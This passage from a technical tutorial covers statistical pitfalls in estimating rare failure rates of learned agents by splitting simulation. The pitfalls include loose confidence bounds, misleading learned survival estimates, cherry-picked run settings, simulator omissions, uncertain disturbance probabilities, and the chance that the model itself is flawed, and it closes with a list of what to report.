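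These intervals assume that every run counts as 1 or 0, so they don't apply directly to splitting. But when each crossing produces a fixed number of copies, the starting particles are independent and the failed weight from each lies between 0 and 1, so the general form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit. For 4,000 starting particles and an estimate of 0.17 in 10,000, the 95% upper limit is about 8 in 10,000, which is close to the limit from 4,000 ordinary test episodes without a failure. The much narrower intervals that people quote for splitting assume that the run has found every important kind of failure.

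An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, so a twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower limit on that rate without further assumptions.

### A learned v that is wrong near s = 1

A network that estimates survival probability can be most misleading in states where it predicts almost certain survival. Suppose 1 corridor episode in 1,000 passes through an unusual state near the start, where the true failure probability is 0.05 but the network's estimate is one in a million. The state adds 5 in 100,000 to the overall failure probability, three times the original corridor's total. If splitting uses the network's output as its score, it makes no extra copies of the particles in this state. A run with 1,000 particles then has a 95% chance of producing no failures from it.

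Rounding can be part of the problem. The largest number below 1 in the common 16-bit format is about 0.9995, so a network that outputs s in this format gives exactly 1 for every corridor position from 8 upwards. It therefore cannot rank the starting position against the next two positions towards failure. Training the network to output log v instead avoids this.

Wrong predictions are harder to detect. The direct test is to collect states for which the network predicts almost no chance of failure and continue the simulation from each of them. Testing many states once is better than testing fewer states many times. If 1 in 1,000 of the collected states is like the one above, running one continuation from each of 30,000 states has a 78% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance falls to 54% if the same number of runs is split into 30 continuations from each of 1,000 states.

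A second splitting run with a different score, such as distance to failure, is also worthwhile. Both estimates are unbiased, so if they differ greatly, at least one run has probably missed some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence that neither run missed any, because both scores may rank the same dangerous state as safe. Separately trained networks tend to disagree about states unlike those in their training data, so comparing several can help to choose which states to test.

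### Choosing settings by their results

As explained earlier, adaptive splitting can set its thresholds from the particles' scores without biasing the estimate. But an engineer who tries several settings and keeps the best-looking result can bias it.

In the corridor with the faulty sensor, suppose the engineer makes five runs with different thresholds and reports the one with the smallest measured error. Runs without a fault have a measured error of about 10%, and runs with a fault have a much larger one. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the five has no fault, so the engineer will almost always report an estimate seven times too low. Averaging the runs with weights based on their measured precision is nearly as bad, because a run without a fault would get more than 20,000 times the weight of a run with one.

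The remedy is to use trial runs to choose the score, the thresholds, the number of particles and the stopping rule, and then to fix them all. The final estimate comes from new runs with new random numbers, and it includes all of those runs. Trial runs can also be included in the average if they are unbiased, but their weights must be fixed beforehand, for example in proportion to the number of particles.

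### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

Everything so far concerns the failure probability in the simulator, which may differ from that in the real world. Using more particles makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this difference.

A simulator may leave out a cause of failure. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but only on dry asphalt and from one starting condition. They varied factors including the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre and the points at which the controller switches phases. The car completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 simulated trials, and in 16.9% of them it was also stable enough afterwards for normal driving.

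The 16.9% is not a success rate for real roads either, because the trials cover every combination of settings once, common or rare, and some settings alter the controller's own switching points. The wider test also leaves out actuator faults, sensor errors and other road users. But its result shows that the first figure gave little information about conditions outside the original test.

The simulator matched a real car in its change of heading, sideways slip and rate of turning (adjusted for speed), but not in its forces or roll angle. An estimate of how often the simulated car spins too far might therefore hold for the real one, but an estimate of how often it rolls over would be much harder to defend.

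López and Azarbahram also run splitting on a generative model that imitates their network simulator and can continue from any saved state. A learned simulator adds another difficulty, because recordings of normal operation contain few near-failures, so a model trained on them has the least data about the states where splitting runs most of its simulations. López and Azarbahram suggest emphasizing those states more in the training data.

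Even a simulator that includes every cause may give the disturbances the wrong probabilities. In the original corridor, suppose the true probability of a step towards failure is 0.26 instead of 0.25. The failure probability rises from 1 in 59,050 to about 1 in 34,900. If the true step probability is 0.30, the failure probability is 1 in 4,785, more than 12 times the original value.

Engineers usually measure such probabilities from recorded data. With 1,000 recorded steps, the 95% range for the step probability is about 0.22 to 0.28, so the failure probability could be anywhere from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 15,000. Reducing this error to 10%, the same as the error from splitting, would take about 53,000 recorded steps. The practical remedy is to repeat the estimate at both ends of the plausible range for the step probability. Past a certain point, collecting more data on the disturbances improves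 the answer more than simulating more episodes.

The third error is relying on the old estimate after someone updates the policy. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a mistake that makes the agent fail once in 1,000 episodes. On average, each update then adds 1 in 100,000 to the failure probability, more than half of the corridor agent's original total. Compressing the network to fit a car's computer also counts as an update. The engineer can reuse the old thresholds and score in the next test, but has to estimate the failure probability again.

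### When the chance of a flawed model dominates

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) · P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) · P(flawed).

In their example, an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If the expert's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

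For the original corridor, suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something important, and that the agent would then fail once in 100 episodes. The result is

0.99 · 1/59,050 + 0.01 · 0.01 ≈ 1.17 in 10,000.

By coincidence, this is the same figure as with the faulty sensor. Here, though, 1.17 in 10,000 is the failure rate an engineer should expect before knowing whether the simulator is right. The agent's actual failure rate will be either about 1 in 59,000 or 1 in 100, and using more particles will not show which.

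Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the two new inputs are guesses, but even crude guesses can show that the calculated probability is not the main concern. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The splitting program described earlier had a calculation error: it mishandled ties and gave an estimate 8,200 times too low.

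Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw is more likely to mean that the calculation understates the risk than that it overstates it. That seems right for the corridor, where correcting the flaw could lower the estimate by at most 1.7 in 100,000 but could raise it by much more.

A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and real trials are especially useful because they do not share the simulator's omissions. If the agent completes 300 real episodes without failing, the chance of the flaw described above falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the overall probability of failure to about 2.2 in 100,000. But the trials would hardly change the chance of a flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 episodes, because an agent with that flaw would complete all 300 without failing about three quarters of the time.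 A second simulator can also help, though less if its builders took the disturbance probabilities from the same recordings.

### What to report

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on making groups of AI agents reliable, gives a good rule for tests that are too small for the claim someone wants to make. They should report "the weakest defensible upper bound rather than a desired risk number". It also asks for the statistical method, confidence level and sample size, and notes that the interval covers sampling error only. For a failure probability from splitting or importance sampling, a reader also needs:

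- the exact versions of the policy and the simulator, the source of the disturbance probabilities, and the known causes of failure that the simulator leaves out;
- the definition of failure, the distribution of starting states, and the treatment of episodes that run out of time;
- the importance function or altered probabilities, the thresholds, the number of particles, and which of these came from trial runs;
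- the result of every final run, including the zeros, and the total number of simulation steps;
- the number of failures, their kinds, and how many separate ancestors they have;
- the number of plain episodes run as a check, and how many of them failed;
- the estimate at other plausible disturbance probabilities, and any allowance for a flawed model as a separate figure.

Suppose ten runs on the corridor with the faulty sensor contain four sudden failures among their 40,000 starting particles. The estimate is 1.17 in 10,000, with 0.17 from gradual failures and 1.0 from sudden ones. The exact interval for four events puts the total between about 0.4 and 2.7 in 10,000. Listing the two parts separately shows that almost all the uncertainty comes from four episodes, all of which began with a dead sensor.
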